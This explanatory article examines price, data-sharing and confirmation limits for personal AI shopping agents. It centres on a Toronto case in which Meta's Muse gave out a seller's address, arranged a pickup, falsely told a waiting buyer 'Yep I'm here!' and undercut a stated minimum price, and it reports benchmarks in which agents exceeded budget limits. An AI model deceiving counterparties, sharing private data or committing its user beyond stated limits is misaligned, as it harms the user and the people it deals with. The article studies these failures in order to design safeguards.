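# Price, data-sharing and confirmation limits for personal AI agents that buy and sell for a user

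## What does a personal agent do in a marketplace deal, and how can it go wrong?

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person, the user. It can do things like send messages or make payments, and can keep working while the user is away. The counterparty is the buyer or seller on the other side of the deal, who may be a human or another agent. People now let personal agents answer strangers, haggle, pay and arrange pickups in their names, which raises the problem of how to limit what an agent may agree to, disclose and say. In September 2026, a man in Toronto let a personal agent sell a keyboard for him, and the sale went wrong in most of the ways these limits are meant to prevent.

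### The keyboard sale

Late that month, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology online, experimented with letting Muse manage his listings on Facebook Marketplace, where people sell used goods locally. Muse is a personal agent that Meta had launched a few weeks earlier. In *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, Robb compares himself to a guinea pig. The keyboard was a Logitech MX Keys Mini. NDTV Profit, working from screenshots that Robb posted, gives the listing price as CA$15.

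A buyer contacted Robb, and messages from Robb's account told him where to collect the keyboard. He said he would try to come that night, and later agreed to come between 8 and 10 pm. He reached Robb's building at about 9:15 and sent several messages. Smartmania, a Czech technology site, reports that he also sent a photograph of the entrance. At 9:27 Robb's account replied, "Yep I'm here!", but Robb was away. The buyer gave up at 9:38 and left Robb a negative rating. Muse apologized to the buyer in Robb's name, and only then told Robb what had happened and offered to try the sale again another day. Business Today's *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user’s address* reports that Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him.

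Robb called the agreed price "lowball", but NDTV Profit does not report the amount. The listing price was CA$15, so Muse could have cost Robb at most CA$15 by accepting less. The more serious harms were a stranger having Robb's address, a wasted trip and a bad rating.

Robb first said, in a post on 27 September, that he had approved none of this. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reported it the next day as a case of an agent giving out an address without permission. David Singleton, a Meta executive who works on Muse, replied on X that he had contacted Robb, and that in earlier similar reports Muse had always turned out to have followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. According to Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, Robb disputed that, saying Muse had asked him nothing about the sale until the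 buyer was already there.

Then Robb and Meta's team went through the records together, and the story changed. During setup, Smartmania reports, Muse had offered Robb a choice between one-time and permanent permission to send Marketplace messages, and he had picked "Allow Always". From then on replies could go out with no further prompt. They followed a template, and the template contained the pickup address that Robb himself had supplied. Singleton said the review found "no breach of privacy controls", as EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports. Robb doesn't deny choosing the setting. His complaint is about how much it covered, because he had taken permission to answer enquiries to be one thing and approval for a stranger to visit his building to be another. He says Meta intends to make the prompt clearer. (The buyer and Robb made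 up, and the buyer later came back and bought something else.)

The two accounts are compatible because Robb never approved this sale but had given permission in advance to send the messages that made it.

Some of the story is still unverified. Meta conducted the review itself, and the clock times come from Muse's own message to Robb, although EconoTimes reports that the Guardian examined messages from the exchange and put the wait at about 20 minutes, which is consistent with those times. The reports also differ on where Muse got the address. EconoTimes says Robb gave it to Muse as the pickup location, while the Los Angeles Times says it was already on the Marketplace profile that he opened to the agent. The difference matters because in the first version he provided the address for this very purpose, whereas in the second Muse got it along with everything else on the profile. Much of the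 dispute depends on the wording of the permission prompt, which these reports do not reproduce.

It is also unclear why the agent acted as it did. NDTV Profit notes that neither the screenshots nor Robb's account explains this. Muse told Robb that "Yep I'm here!" was an auto-reply. If so, the system sent a stock answer regardless of where Robb was, and the fix is to change that answer. If the language model instead generated the line as a plausible reply to a waiting buyer, the fix is harder. Muse's message cannot settle which happened, because a model's explanation of its own error is also generated text and may not match what happened inside the system.

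### Permission for a task and approval of an action

"Allow Always" is a standing permission, which the user gives once and which covers all later actions of a kind. Robb also expected confirmation, meaning that the user sees the details of one specific action and approves it before the agent takes it. With both in place, the agent could work on a sale, but the user would still decide whether a particular buyer gets the item at a particular price that night.

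A standing permission to send Marketplace messages doesn't restrict what they contain. An agent with that permission can answer a question about a keyboard's layout, but it can also accept an offer, give out the user's home address, or promise that someone will be downstairs at nine.

Meta builds confirmations into Muse. *Introducing Muse*, Meta's US launch statement, gives sending an email and making a purchase as examples of actions that need the user's approval, but Robb's sale involved neither. Even where a check exists, an earlier choice of "always" can stop the prompt from appearing. SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel, a separate program that vets whatever Muse sends to the outside world, prompts the user only when it finds no existing policy authorizing the action. If that description is right, the system may have worked as designed, with Robb's one tap serving as the policy.

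AI Engineer's *Agentic Commerce*, a reference chapter for software developers, makes the same distinction for purchases. An exact approval covers one purchase, with specified items, merchant, delivery address, total and time period. A standing mandate lets the agent make future choices within limits, and must state what may vary under each of those terms and how far. From here on, "mandate" means a machine-readable, usually signed statement of what the user has authorized the agent to do. By comparison, the permission Robb gave, as the press describes it, specified a kind of message and a duration (forever), but no price, buyer, place or hours.

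Standing permissions can be much tighter than this. AI Engineer gives the example of an Amazon feature that lets eligible Prime members set a target price for one item, which Amazon then buys automatically if the price falls that far. The request expires after six months. This user has also approved a purchase in advance and may be asleep when it happens, but only whether and when Amazon will buy the item is left undecided.

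Selling needs the same care. According to the chapter, an agent with permission to answer questions about a product does not thereby have permission to lower the price or promise a delivery. New shop employees learn this distinction in their first week, but a personal agent has no such training period, so somebody has to write the distinction down. The setting Robb chose did not include it.

Standing permission can still be reasonable. A seller whose listing draws forty messages asking whether the item is still available does not want forty prompts, and an agent that sent them would be worse than no agent. But the category "marketplace messages" is a poor basis for deciding when the agent can act without confirmation. The stage of the deal is a better basis, because the stages differ in how much the user can take back.

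### The stages of a deal, and what the user can undo

A seller can reverse nearly everything about a **listing**. They can edit or delete the description, price and rough location at any time, and nobody has relied on these details until somebody answers. Software already does much of the work of listing and replying. *Facebook Marketplace's New Meta AI Tools Make Selling Faster and Easier* (Meta, 2026) announced tools that create a listing with a single click and draft answers to buyers with AI. The seller can fix a wrong price in a minute, but deleting a home address may not undo the disclosure, since the seller cannot know who has already read it.

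At the **enquiry** stage, buyers ask about condition, location and whether the item is still for sale. An agent that misdescribes a keyboard can correct itself if the buyer has not yet acted on the description, but it cannot take back personal data it has shared. Robb says Muse gave his address "when the guy asked". Human sellers usually share their address when asked too, but they generally decide first whether the person asking is serious. Enquiries are also the point where text from strangers starts to reach the agent, which creates a risk of prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text from an outside party as instructions. This buyer asked an ordinary question, and nothing in the reports suggests that he attempted prompt injection.

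An **offer** proposes terms. The side that made it can usually withdraw it before the other side accepts, and a counteroffer replaces the old terms with new ones. But an offer also reveals how far its maker will go, and withdrawing it doesn't undo that. Once a selling agent has proposed CA$10, that buyer is unlikely to pay CA$14. This is why it mattered that, on another of Robb's items, Muse suggested he would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, an error that Meta acknowledged.

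At **acceptance**, the agent makes a commitment, meaning a statement or action that others may rely on as binding the user. Whether it legally binds Robb is a separate question. The harm from backing out depends mostly on timing. While the buyer is still at home, cancelling takes one slightly awkward message. Once he has set out, it wastes his journey, and by 9:38 pm Robb's rating had suffered too. Asking the user to confirm is therefore most useful just before acceptance and quickly becomes less useful afterwards. Muse didn't tell Robb about the deal until late that night, when he could no longer decide anything.

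In a local pickup, **payment** usually happens at the door, and the keyboard sale never got that far. A buying agent pays earlier, and this stage has the best remedies when something goes wrong. A card hold reserves money before the merchant collects it, and cancelling the hold releases the money. According to Meta, qualifying purchases that Muse makes through Link, a Stripe payment service, come with free coverage for damaged or lost items and a return guarantee. Revoking the agent's permission stops it from acting further but, as AI Engineer points out, does not by itself cancel the orders it has already placed, though people may well assume that it does.

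**Handover** moves the item from one person to another. A meeting at the seller's home can't be undone the way a shipped parcel can be returned, because the visitor then knows where the seller lives and perhaps what else is in the flat. Robb, who lives in a building with security, told the Associated Press that it could have been far worse if the stranger had turned up at the house of someone more vulnerable.

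Messages can be harder to undo than the payment, even though the payment stage involves the most money. Meta's standard example of an action that needs approval is a purchase, which can be refunded. In Robb's sale, nobody could undo the disclosure of the address or the buyer's wasted evening, and both resulted from ordinary messages. Requiring approval for purchases makes sense for an agent that shops at large retailers, where the price is on the page and the delivery address goes to a courier. It works poorly for a sale between two private people, where almost everything that can hurt the user happens in the chat.

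### Which limit would have stopped which failure

A bad price is the simplest failure to match to a limit. A price floor is the least a selling agent may accept after all deductions, and a price cap is the most a buying agent may commit the user to pay, including all charges. Both start from the user's reservation price, which is the worst price at which the user would still rather deal than not. If Robb would rather keep the keyboard than sell it for less than CA$10, his reservation price is CA$10, and a floor at or above that would have prevented a sale for less. The reports mention a minimum for the other item but none for the keyboard, so Muse may not have broken any price instruction in the sale that became famous.

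The message "Yep I'm here!" is an availability claim, meaning a statement to a counterparty about where the user is or when the user can meet. It was false, and it probably helped keep a man standing outside for another eleven minutes.

| What went wrong | Limit that would have stopped it | What would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Muse accepted a low offer | A price floor for the keyboard | A buyer who met the floor could still have turned up unannounced |
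| Muse gave out the home address | A data-sharing rule that holds the address back until the user approves a particular buyer | Muse could still have sold too cheaply |
| Muse agreed to an evening pickup | Confirmation of the time and place | Muse could still have given the address to other people who asked |
| Muse told the waiting buyer that Robb was there | A rule that Muse makes availability claims only on facts the user has confirmed | The buyer would still have made the trip for nothing |
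| Robb learned of the deal late at night | An alert to the user as soon as the agent makes a commitment | The address would already have gone out |

Of these, confirmation of the pickup would have helped Robb the most. A single prompt that afternoon with the buyer's name, the price, the address and the hours would have let him refuse the price, withhold the address or choose another day. If he had agreed, he would have known to be at home. This works only if Muse withholds the address until he answers, so confirmation has to be combined with the data-sharing rule. Robb used Muse to avoid some online bargaining, and being interrupted over a CA$15 keyboard takes back some of the effort he saved. Many people would readily accept a bad price on a sale this small, but far fewer would accept an unannounced visitor. That is a case for letting the agent settle small sums alone but having it ask about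 every meeting, whatever the item's price.

A user can set a limit by telling the agent, as Robb did when he told Muse never to agree to a pickup without asking. Muse replied that it would follow a stricter approach, but a limit set this way holds only as long as the model keeps following it. Robb had also given Muse a minimum price for another item, and Muse went $100 below it. That is only one incident, but it suggests that an agent's promise is weak protection for a home address. The alternative is a policy check, a program outside the language model that allows an action, blocks it or sends it to the user.

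The system also kept authorization records, which are stored evidence of what the user permitted, what the agent did, and under which permission. They didn't prevent anything, but they settled much of the dispute. For the first few days, the public had only Robb's posts and Singleton's general remarks about earlier cases, and no outsider could tell who was right. The records showed that Robb had given the permission but misread it. This is probably a more common problem than an agent acting without permission, since anybody can misread a prompt.

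### Which agents can transact today

Muse is the most prominent of them. Meta announced it on 8 September 2026, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). It runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with a browser, and keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta advertises that Muse negotiates for people, for example to sell a car for more money, so Robb used it for the kind of task the company intended. By 9 November it had more than 11 million users in the United States and Canada, according to Ingham's *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (2026).

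Muse then launched in the UK on 24 November. Clifton (2026) writes in *Meta’s AI agent Muse launches in the UK* that it was the first AI agent product from a Big Tech company in the country. Muse can pay through Link, whose wallet gives the agent a substitute card instead of the user's real one, or through Shopify's Shop Pay at stores that support it. The retail partners in Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) include Argos, Currys, Sainsbury's and easyJet. Meta still promises, as it did in September, that Muse asks before important actions, "like sending an email or making a purchase". The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* reports that two regulators spoke to Meta before the launch. The Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees data protection, said Meta had committed to a voluntary scheme of monitoring and reporting. The Competition and Markets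 Authority said its talks had led to changes intended to make the app's terms fairer.

It is harder to tell how far rival agents go in a deal. OpenAI has released "always on" helpers called dots, which work with ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams. Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's X, went into beta in August, and Robb has been trying it since he disconnected Muse from most of his apps. The Los Angeles Times story describes dots as carrying out day-to-day tasks for people and mentions no haggling by either product. OpenAI's Instant Checkout, from September 2025, was more cautious by design, since users confirmed the order, shipping and payment details themselves and merchants still decided whether to accept the order. DoorDash has an agent that takes orders by text message and reportedly serves 20,000 iPhone users in the United States (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse can skip ads yet still shape Instagram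 ads, MBI argues*).

A user's permission is not always enough for an agent to act, because sellers also set limits. Amazon, for example, has blocked Muse from shopping on its site.

### Kasbah, 1996

Amazon's block has a precedent in BargainFinder, a 1995 experiment that queried online CD shops and compared their prices. Some of the shops blocked it, in part because comparing only prices hid what they spent on service. BargainFinder only searched, and a person still had to make the purchase.

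A year later Chavez and Maes built Kasbah, a prototype marketplace in which software agents negotiated with one another on their users' behalf. According to AI Engineer, the user set price boundaries and a deadline and could choose to keep the final approval. The price boundaries are equivalent to today's price floors and caps. A selling agent can use the floor to decide which offers to refuse, but it also needs the deadline to decide how long to hold out for more. Final approval is equivalent to confirmation, and because it was optional, Kasbah's users faced the same choice that Robb did, between being asked and not being interrupted.

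In the trial, people traded playing cards for play money, so nobody lost real money on a badly negotiated deal. They also carried out the physical exchange themselves. Muse, by contrast, writes free text to strangers, had access to Robb's address, and tried to manage the meeting as well as the price. It therefore needs rules on personal data and on claims about availability, which price boundaries and a deadline do not cover.

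## How should a price limit be written, and do agents keep to it?

Robb's minimum price for his other item was a single number, about as simple as a limit can be. Muse apparently undercut it by $100 in conversation, though the Los Angeles Times reports no sale at the lower price. More careful wording prevents some failures of this kind but not all, because agents sometimes break limits that their users have stated plainly.

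### The prices an agent needs

"Don't pay more than $200" gives a negotiating agent a limit, but no first offer to make or price to aim for. Suppose a user wants to buy a used bicycle. Her reservation price is $210, because above that she would rather keep taking the bus. She sets the price cap slightly lower, at $200, in case the bicycle is in worse condition than it looks in the photographs. Her target price, which the agent should try to get, is $150. The opening offer, the first price the agent proposes, is $120, which leaves room to raise it. For a seller the order is reversed, with the opening offer highest and the reservation price lowest.

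| Price | Buying a bicycle | Selling one |
|---|---|---|
| Opening offer | $120 | $260 |
| Target price | $150 | $220 |
| Cap or floor | at most $200, all charges included | at least $180, after deductions |
| Reservation price | $210 | $170 |

Limits and targets are easy to confuse even when they are written down separately. The prompt for an AI freight broker in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) lists a minimum, a maximum and a target rate, which it labels the ideal settlement. It also includes an instruction to settle as close to the minimum as possible, which makes it unclear what the target is for. A user who types "ideally $150, but get it as cheap as you can" creates the same problem.

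The opening offer affects the final price. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), a study of bargaining between large language models (LLMs), higher opening prices from the seller generally led to higher final prices, and buyers paid less on average when they made the first offer. One buyer offered $480, went down to $475 and then $450, then returned to $480 and closed there. People rarely bargain like that, since the seller learns that the lower offers meant nothing. Adding a rule that a buying agent's offers may only go up would prevent this.

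### A cap has to cover the total

A cap limits what leaves the user's account, while the two sides usually haggle over the item price. Somebody has to convert one into the other. If C is the cap, r a percentage fee on the item price p, and s a fixed charge such as shipping, the agent may agree to p only if

p(1 + r) + s ≤ C, which means p ≤ (C − s) / (1 + r).

With a $200 cap, a 5% fee and $15 shipping, the item price p must satisfy 1.05p + 15 ≤ 200, so it can be at most $176.19. An agent that compared only the item price with the cap could agree to $200 and commit the user to $225. If the marketplace also charges its 5% fee on shipping, the condition becomes 1.05(p + 15) ≤ 200 and the maximum item price falls to $175.47.

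This works only if the agent knows the charges, and often it doesn't. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which tests how ready online shops are for AI buyers, describes a gap in a US federal rule. Since May 2025, the rule has required prices for short-term lodging and live-event tickets to disclose the total, but that total may leave out shipping and government charges if the buyer learns of them before agreeing to pay. A page that says tax will be added at checkout can therefore comply and still leave an agent unable to check the full price against its budget. The paper points out that a user can tell an agent to stop when it cannot put an upper bound on the total. If it can, the agent can use the worst case. For example, if tax on the bicycle could be up to 10% of the item price, the condition becomes 1.15p + 15 ≤ 200, and the agent shouldn't accept an item price above $160.86.

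Some shops deliberately add charges late in a purchase. *DECEPTICON* (2025) studies how manipulative web design affects agents and includes the reasoning that agents wrote while shopping. One agent, buying a 3D printer for $459.40, noted that the shop had preselected express shipping for almost ten dollars, called this a bit pricey, and kept looking for the checkout button. Another found a packaging item in its basket alongside the headset stand it wanted, noted that the total of $928.20 was higher than it had anticipated, and went ahead. These two examples don't show how common the behavior is, but both agents noticed the extra cost and still continued with the purchase, which is a good reason to repeat the price check on the final page, using the final total.

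### Several offers at once

A cap on each purchase doesn't limit the agent's total spending. Suppose the user wants a bicycle and a desk, will pay up to $200 for each, and has $300 in total. The agent offers $170 for the bicycle and, before that seller replies, offers $170 for the desk. Both offers are within the cap, but if both sellers accept, the user owes $340, which is $40 more than they have.

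The agent therefore has to count money it has promised as well as money it has spent:

money spent + live offers + new offer ≤ budget.

Here the bicycle offer passes (0 + 0 + 170 ≤ 300) and the desk offer fails (0 + 170 + 170 = 340). The agent can offer up to $130 for the desk, or withdraw the bicycle offer first. Every figure in the sum should include charges. The program that approves an offer also has to set the money aside at that moment, or it could approve offers in two parallel conversations against the same $300.

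An offer stays open until the other side rejects it, the agent withdraws it, or it expires. Without an expiry time, the bicycle seller could accept two weeks later, after the agent has spent the money on something else. The agent can avoid this by writing "I can do $170 if you let me know by tomorrow at six", which is a normal thing to say to a stranger.

The rule slows the search, because an agent with $300 can have only one $170 offer open at a time, even if most sellers reject such offers. The agent could instead ask several sellers whether they would consider about $170. This isn't meant as an offer they can accept, but a seller may well read it as one.

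A budget also doesn't limit quantity. With $400 to spend, an agent could buy two bicycles at $170 each without breaking any rule, so the instruction should say how many to buy. A selling agent is limited by the number of items the user has, so it shouldn't have two open offers to sell the same keyboard.

### Floors, currencies and bundles

A floor needs the same treatment as a cap, with the deductions on the other side. If the marketplace takes a fraction f of the price, the seller pays s for postage, and the user wants to keep at least F, then

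p(1 − f) − s ≥ F, which means p ≥ (F + s) / (1 − f).

If the user's floor is $100 after a 10% fee and $8 postage, the lowest acceptable price is (100 + 8) / 0.9 = $120. An agent that accepted $100 would leave the user with $82. If the buyer collects the item and pays cash, with no fee, $100 is enough. So a buyer who agrees to $100 and later asks for the item to be posted has in effect proposed a lower price, and the agent should treat the request as a new offer.

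A limit also needs a currency. Suppose the cap is US$200 and a Canadian seller asks CA$260. That is US$195 at an exchange rate of 0.75, but a 3% card fee for foreign purchases raises it to US$200.85. The agent should include the fee when it converts the price and leave a small margin, because the rate can change before payment.

Limits should also expire, as Amazon's target-price requests do after six months. A $90 floor for a concert ticket is sensible well before the show, but an hour before the doors open, the user would gladly take $30. For something that loses value on a known date, the user can write a schedule of floors instead of a single one.

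A user might set floors of $40 for a keyboard and $25 for a mouse, then get an offer of $60 for the bundle. Checking each item separately achieves little, because the agent can split the $60 between them however it chooses. The natural default is to set the bundle's floor at the sum of the two floors, here $65, less any postage saved by sending one parcel. A user who would accept less to sell both together can say so. Trades are harder because a limit in dollars doesn't help the agent value an old guitar offered in exchange, so the agent should probably ask the user.

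### Permission to offer and permission to accept

A user might reasonably let an agent propose prices but want to approve any acceptance. However, if the other side can close the deal by accepting the agent's offer, permission to make offers is also permission to commit the user. So either the agent has to say that its offers depend on the user's approval, or each offer has to pass the same price check as an acceptance.

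The check should run before the agent sends a price to the other side. A check that ran only when Muse accepted a deal would have missed its $100 error, which was in the price Muse suggested Robb would take. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), which trains an AI seller against simulated buyers, checks the buyers' offers before the seller sees them. If an offer exceeds that buyer's private budget, the paper's code blocks it and makes the model generate another.

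A price limit is easier to enforce when offers have a fixed form. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft in which a business's agent sends an order proposal listing items and prices, and a customer's agent accepts by paying for that specific proposal. Ordinary text messages can't conclude a deal there. On Facebook Marketplace, an offer is often just a sentence in a chat, and a program has to work out whether "he could maybe do 80" contains an offer. It is safest to treat any price the agent mentions as one somebody may hold the user to.

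The whole instruction for the bicycle might be: "Buy one used road bicycle. Aim for US$150 and pay at most $200, including every charge. Keep the total of purchases and open offers under $300. Let each offer lapse after a day. Ask before agreeing to a bundle or a trade. Stop on Sunday at 6 pm." That is a lot for a user to specify, but most of it could be default settings, with the user filling in the prices.

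### How often agents break a stated limit

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether agents keep to a price limit. The study collected the retail prices of 100 real products, from electronics to cars and houses, and had GPT-4o estimate the seller's cost for each. Nine models then bargained over 50 of the products, each playing both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for up to 30 rounds. The prompt told the buyer not to exceed its budget under any circumstances. There were five budget levels, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. At the lowest level, no deal could satisfy both sides, so the correct move was to walk away.

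All nine models went over budget in some negotiations. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, did so in 11.76% of them, GPT-3.5 in 6.25% and Qwen2.5-14B in 4.78%. The other six ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 2.98% for o4-mini. The paper's text gives GPT-3.5 a rate above 10%, which doesn't match its table. As sellers, the models went below cost in 0.31% to 7.91% of negotiations, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in almost 18.5% when it faced buyers with the lowest budget.

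These averages understate the problem for a user with a tight budget. All the breaches came from the three tightest of the five budgets. If the averages weight the five budgets equally, Qwen2.5-7B broke those three about 20% of the time, and o4-mini about 5%. The breaches can also be large. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when its user wanted to spend $500.

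The study also measured only the item price. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract prices from the conversation and told it to ignore extras such as warranties and insurance. A buyer that stayed within budget on a car and then agreed to a $1,200 warranty would have counted as compliant. The results therefore don't measure how well agents keep to a cap on total cost, which is the kind a user needs.

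Those models are old now, and newer ones do better. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models a reservation price as a hard limit and had each one negotiate 1,800 times against a simulated counterparty whose hidden limits the researchers knew. Critical violations included breaking the reservation price, leaving the permitted price range and making invalid moves. Seven models had none, among them Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The worst, Qwen3.6-Plus, had them in 2.06% of negotiations, or about 37 of the 1,800.

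In a third of the negotiations, no price could suit both sides. GLM-5.1 went past its own reservation price in some of these but never closed a deal in any of them, so the breaches must have been in offers that the simulated counterparty didn't accept. Counting only bad deals would have missed these breaches.

The good results also come from agents that entered each price in a separate field, which is easier to get right than handling a chat with a stranger who is also asking about the pedals. Neither study included a Meta model, so Robb's case is still the only public evidence on price limits for Muse.

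### Limits the agent has to calculate

Agents do much worse when they have to work out the limit themselves. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a total payment, and the prompts gave them the formulas for their profits. The least capable group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the most capable. Liang and Xu conclude that weaker models need an automated profit check before they accept a contract.

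*TERMS-Bench* has a similar result. GPT-4o-mini had no critical violations when Zhang and colleagues simply gave it a reservation price, but they report a negative-profit close rate of 32.6% for it in a commercial version of the test. In that version, the agent plays a merchant who buys n units at price p and resells them at v, with a fulfilment cost c for each unit and a fixed overhead h. Its profit is n(v − p − c) − h, so it breaks even at p = v − c − h/n. With a resale price of $50, a fulfilment cost of $5, an overhead of $20 and ten units, the break-even price is $43, so an agent that pays $46 because it can resell at $50 loses money.

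The two versions differ in other ways, so arithmetic may not explain all of that. Still, the fix is simple. Ordinary software can convert a $200 cap into a maximum item price of $176.19, give the agent that price, and recalculate it whenever the shipping or fees change. The model then only has to compare two prices, which current models do quite reliably.

### Better agents, better prices

Keeping to a limit and getting a good price are different skills. GPT-4o-mini had no critical violations in the main *TERMS-Bench* test but got the worst prices of the 13 models. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest price the buyer would pay each agent captured for its own side. GPT-4o-mini averaged 19%, partly because it failed to close almost half the possible deals. A simple program that always conceded 1% of the remaining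 distance to its limit averaged 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 69%. Among models that closed at least 97% of the possible deals, the share still ranged from 52% to 69%. If a seller would accept $100 and the buyer would pay $200, that is roughly the difference between paying $148 and $131, both of which a $200 cap permits.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the same thing with real belongings. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees and gave each a budget of $100. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices, and Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for each person's agent. The agents then traded on Slack, with no human approval of any deal. Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant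 had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants exchanged their belongings only in one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Across all 782 deals in the four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so these differences aren't trivial. The gap was occasionally much bigger. A broken folding bicycle, with the same owner and the same buyer, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

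The participants didn't seem to notice a difference between the two models' deals. On a seven-point scale where 4 was perfectly fair, they gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. The experiment was small, the participants were colleagues of the people running it, and nobody was trying to cheat. But if people can't judge their agent's bargaining from the deal it gets, their satisfaction is poor evidence that it bargained well.

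Telling the agent to bargain hard didn't help either. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less. The prices in a user's instructions probably deserve more attention than the tone.

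Zhu and colleagues found a gap in the same direction. They compared 39 negotiations that every pairing of models had completed, using DeepSeek-R1 bargaining against itself as the baseline. Buyers with a weaker model paid 1% to 2% more than in the baseline, and sellers with a weaker model received 7% to 14% less. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so houses dominate these figures, which may not apply to cheaper goods such as used keyboards.

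A user also can't simply pick the model with the best general reputation. Liang and Xu found that the more capable model within one company's range usually captured more of the gain, but this pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's most capable Qwen model was the weakest seller against other companies' models and kept only 27% of the gain, while Google's Gemini took 67% as a buyer.

### What a cap cannot do

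A price cap keeps an agent from badly overpaying but doesn't help it get a good price, as the folding bicycle sale shows. The buyer had $100 to spend, and his agent disclosed this in its advertisement (a problem for the data-sharing rules). The Opus seller asked $75, the buyer's agent countered with $55, and they settled at $65. A $100 cap would have allowed any price up to $100, including both this one and the $38 price from the other market.

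A high cap may even lead an agent to pay more. Zhu and colleagues found that agents with generous budgets tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it was within budget, although they were told to get the lowest price possible. The average discount varied by almost nine percentage points across budget levels. Part of that difference may arise because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only buy at a discount. Clearer evidence is that several models sometimes paid more than the retail price when their budget was 20% above it. This often happened after the buyer had revealed its budget and the seller had raised its price to match.

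One fix is to let the agent pay no more than the lower of the user's cap and the ordinary retail price, so that it can't overpay in the sense that Zhu and colleagues measured. For used goods, which have no retail price, recent sale prices for similar items can be used instead. A stricter fix is to give the model only the target price and leave the real cap in the policy check. If the seller won't come down to $150, the agent has to ask before going higher. Because the model doesn't have the real cap, it can't drift towards it or reveal it. Zhu and colleagues always put the budget in the prompt, so their results don't show how well this would work. It would certainly mean more questions for the user.

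A price cap also doesn't control what the agent buys. In *Magentic Marketplace*, customers' agents looked for the restaurant or contractor that met all of the customer's requirements at the lowest price. An order that missed a requirement counted as worthless, so the customer lost money on it even if the price was low. The agents, running on models from 2025, came close to the best possible result only when the researchers gave them the three best-matching businesses. When the agents had to search for themselves, going from three search results to a hundred cut customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

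One likely reason is that the agents hardly compared offers. Depending on the model and the market, they took the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third. Telling an agent to collect three prices before accepting any may not be enough by itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all the businesses it found, and Bansal and colleagues saw no link between wider searching and better results. The agent also has to compare the offers against the user's list of requirements, and ordinary software can make it do so before it pays. This comparison can't account for anything the user never mentioned. In *Project Deal*, Claude bought one participant the exact snowboard he already owned, which he discovered when he went to collect it.

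Tight limits can lose deals and waste time. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, some buyer agents with low budgets kept pressing for a discount after the seller had named a final price, until the 30 rounds ran out. Qwen2.5-7B was especially prone to this. In a real marketplace this would waste the seller's time, so a price limit should come with a limit on rounds or time. A tight limit can also lose the user something she wants. If she sets a cap of $200 and the seller's last price is $203, an agent that walks away has followed its instructions but lost her a bicycle she would have bought for $210. The agent should ask her before accepting $203.

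## Which personal data may the agent share, with whom and when?

An agent that sells things for someone can use that person's home address to find the nearest station or rule out buyers who live too far away, and neither use requires telling buyers the address. In the Toronto sale, Robb had somehow let Muse have his address, and the harm came when Muse passed it on. Rules on personal data therefore have to set separate limits on what the agent may know and what it may tell other people.

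### The same fact, a different recipient

Much of the research on this problem builds on contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in a 2004 law review article. The theory treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information, so a fact that should be kept from one person may be fine to share with another. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person the information is about), the type of data, and the terms on which it is shared, such as a promise of confidentiality. A flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of the situation.

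Changing any one of these can change whether the agent may share the data. The agent may give a seller's address to a courier collecting a parcel, but not to someone who has only asked whether the keyboard has a French layout. If the agent tells a buyer when the seller's flatmate gets home, the subject is now the flatmate, and the seller may have no right to approve the disclosure. The terms matter too. Two people about to meet often swap phone numbers, and each accepts the risk partly because the other does.

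A personal agent can do little to enforce the terms on which it shares data. A buyer who gets a phone number "just for tonight" can keep it indefinitely. The agent should assume that recipients will keep whatever it sends and may pass it on, so it has to protect the user mainly by choosing whom to send data to and when.

### A disclosure table for a local sale

Here is one way to make those choices for a private seller, using the stages of a deal from listing to handover.

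| Data | Who may receive it | Earliest stage | Confirmation needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | Anyone who asks about the item | Enquiry | No |
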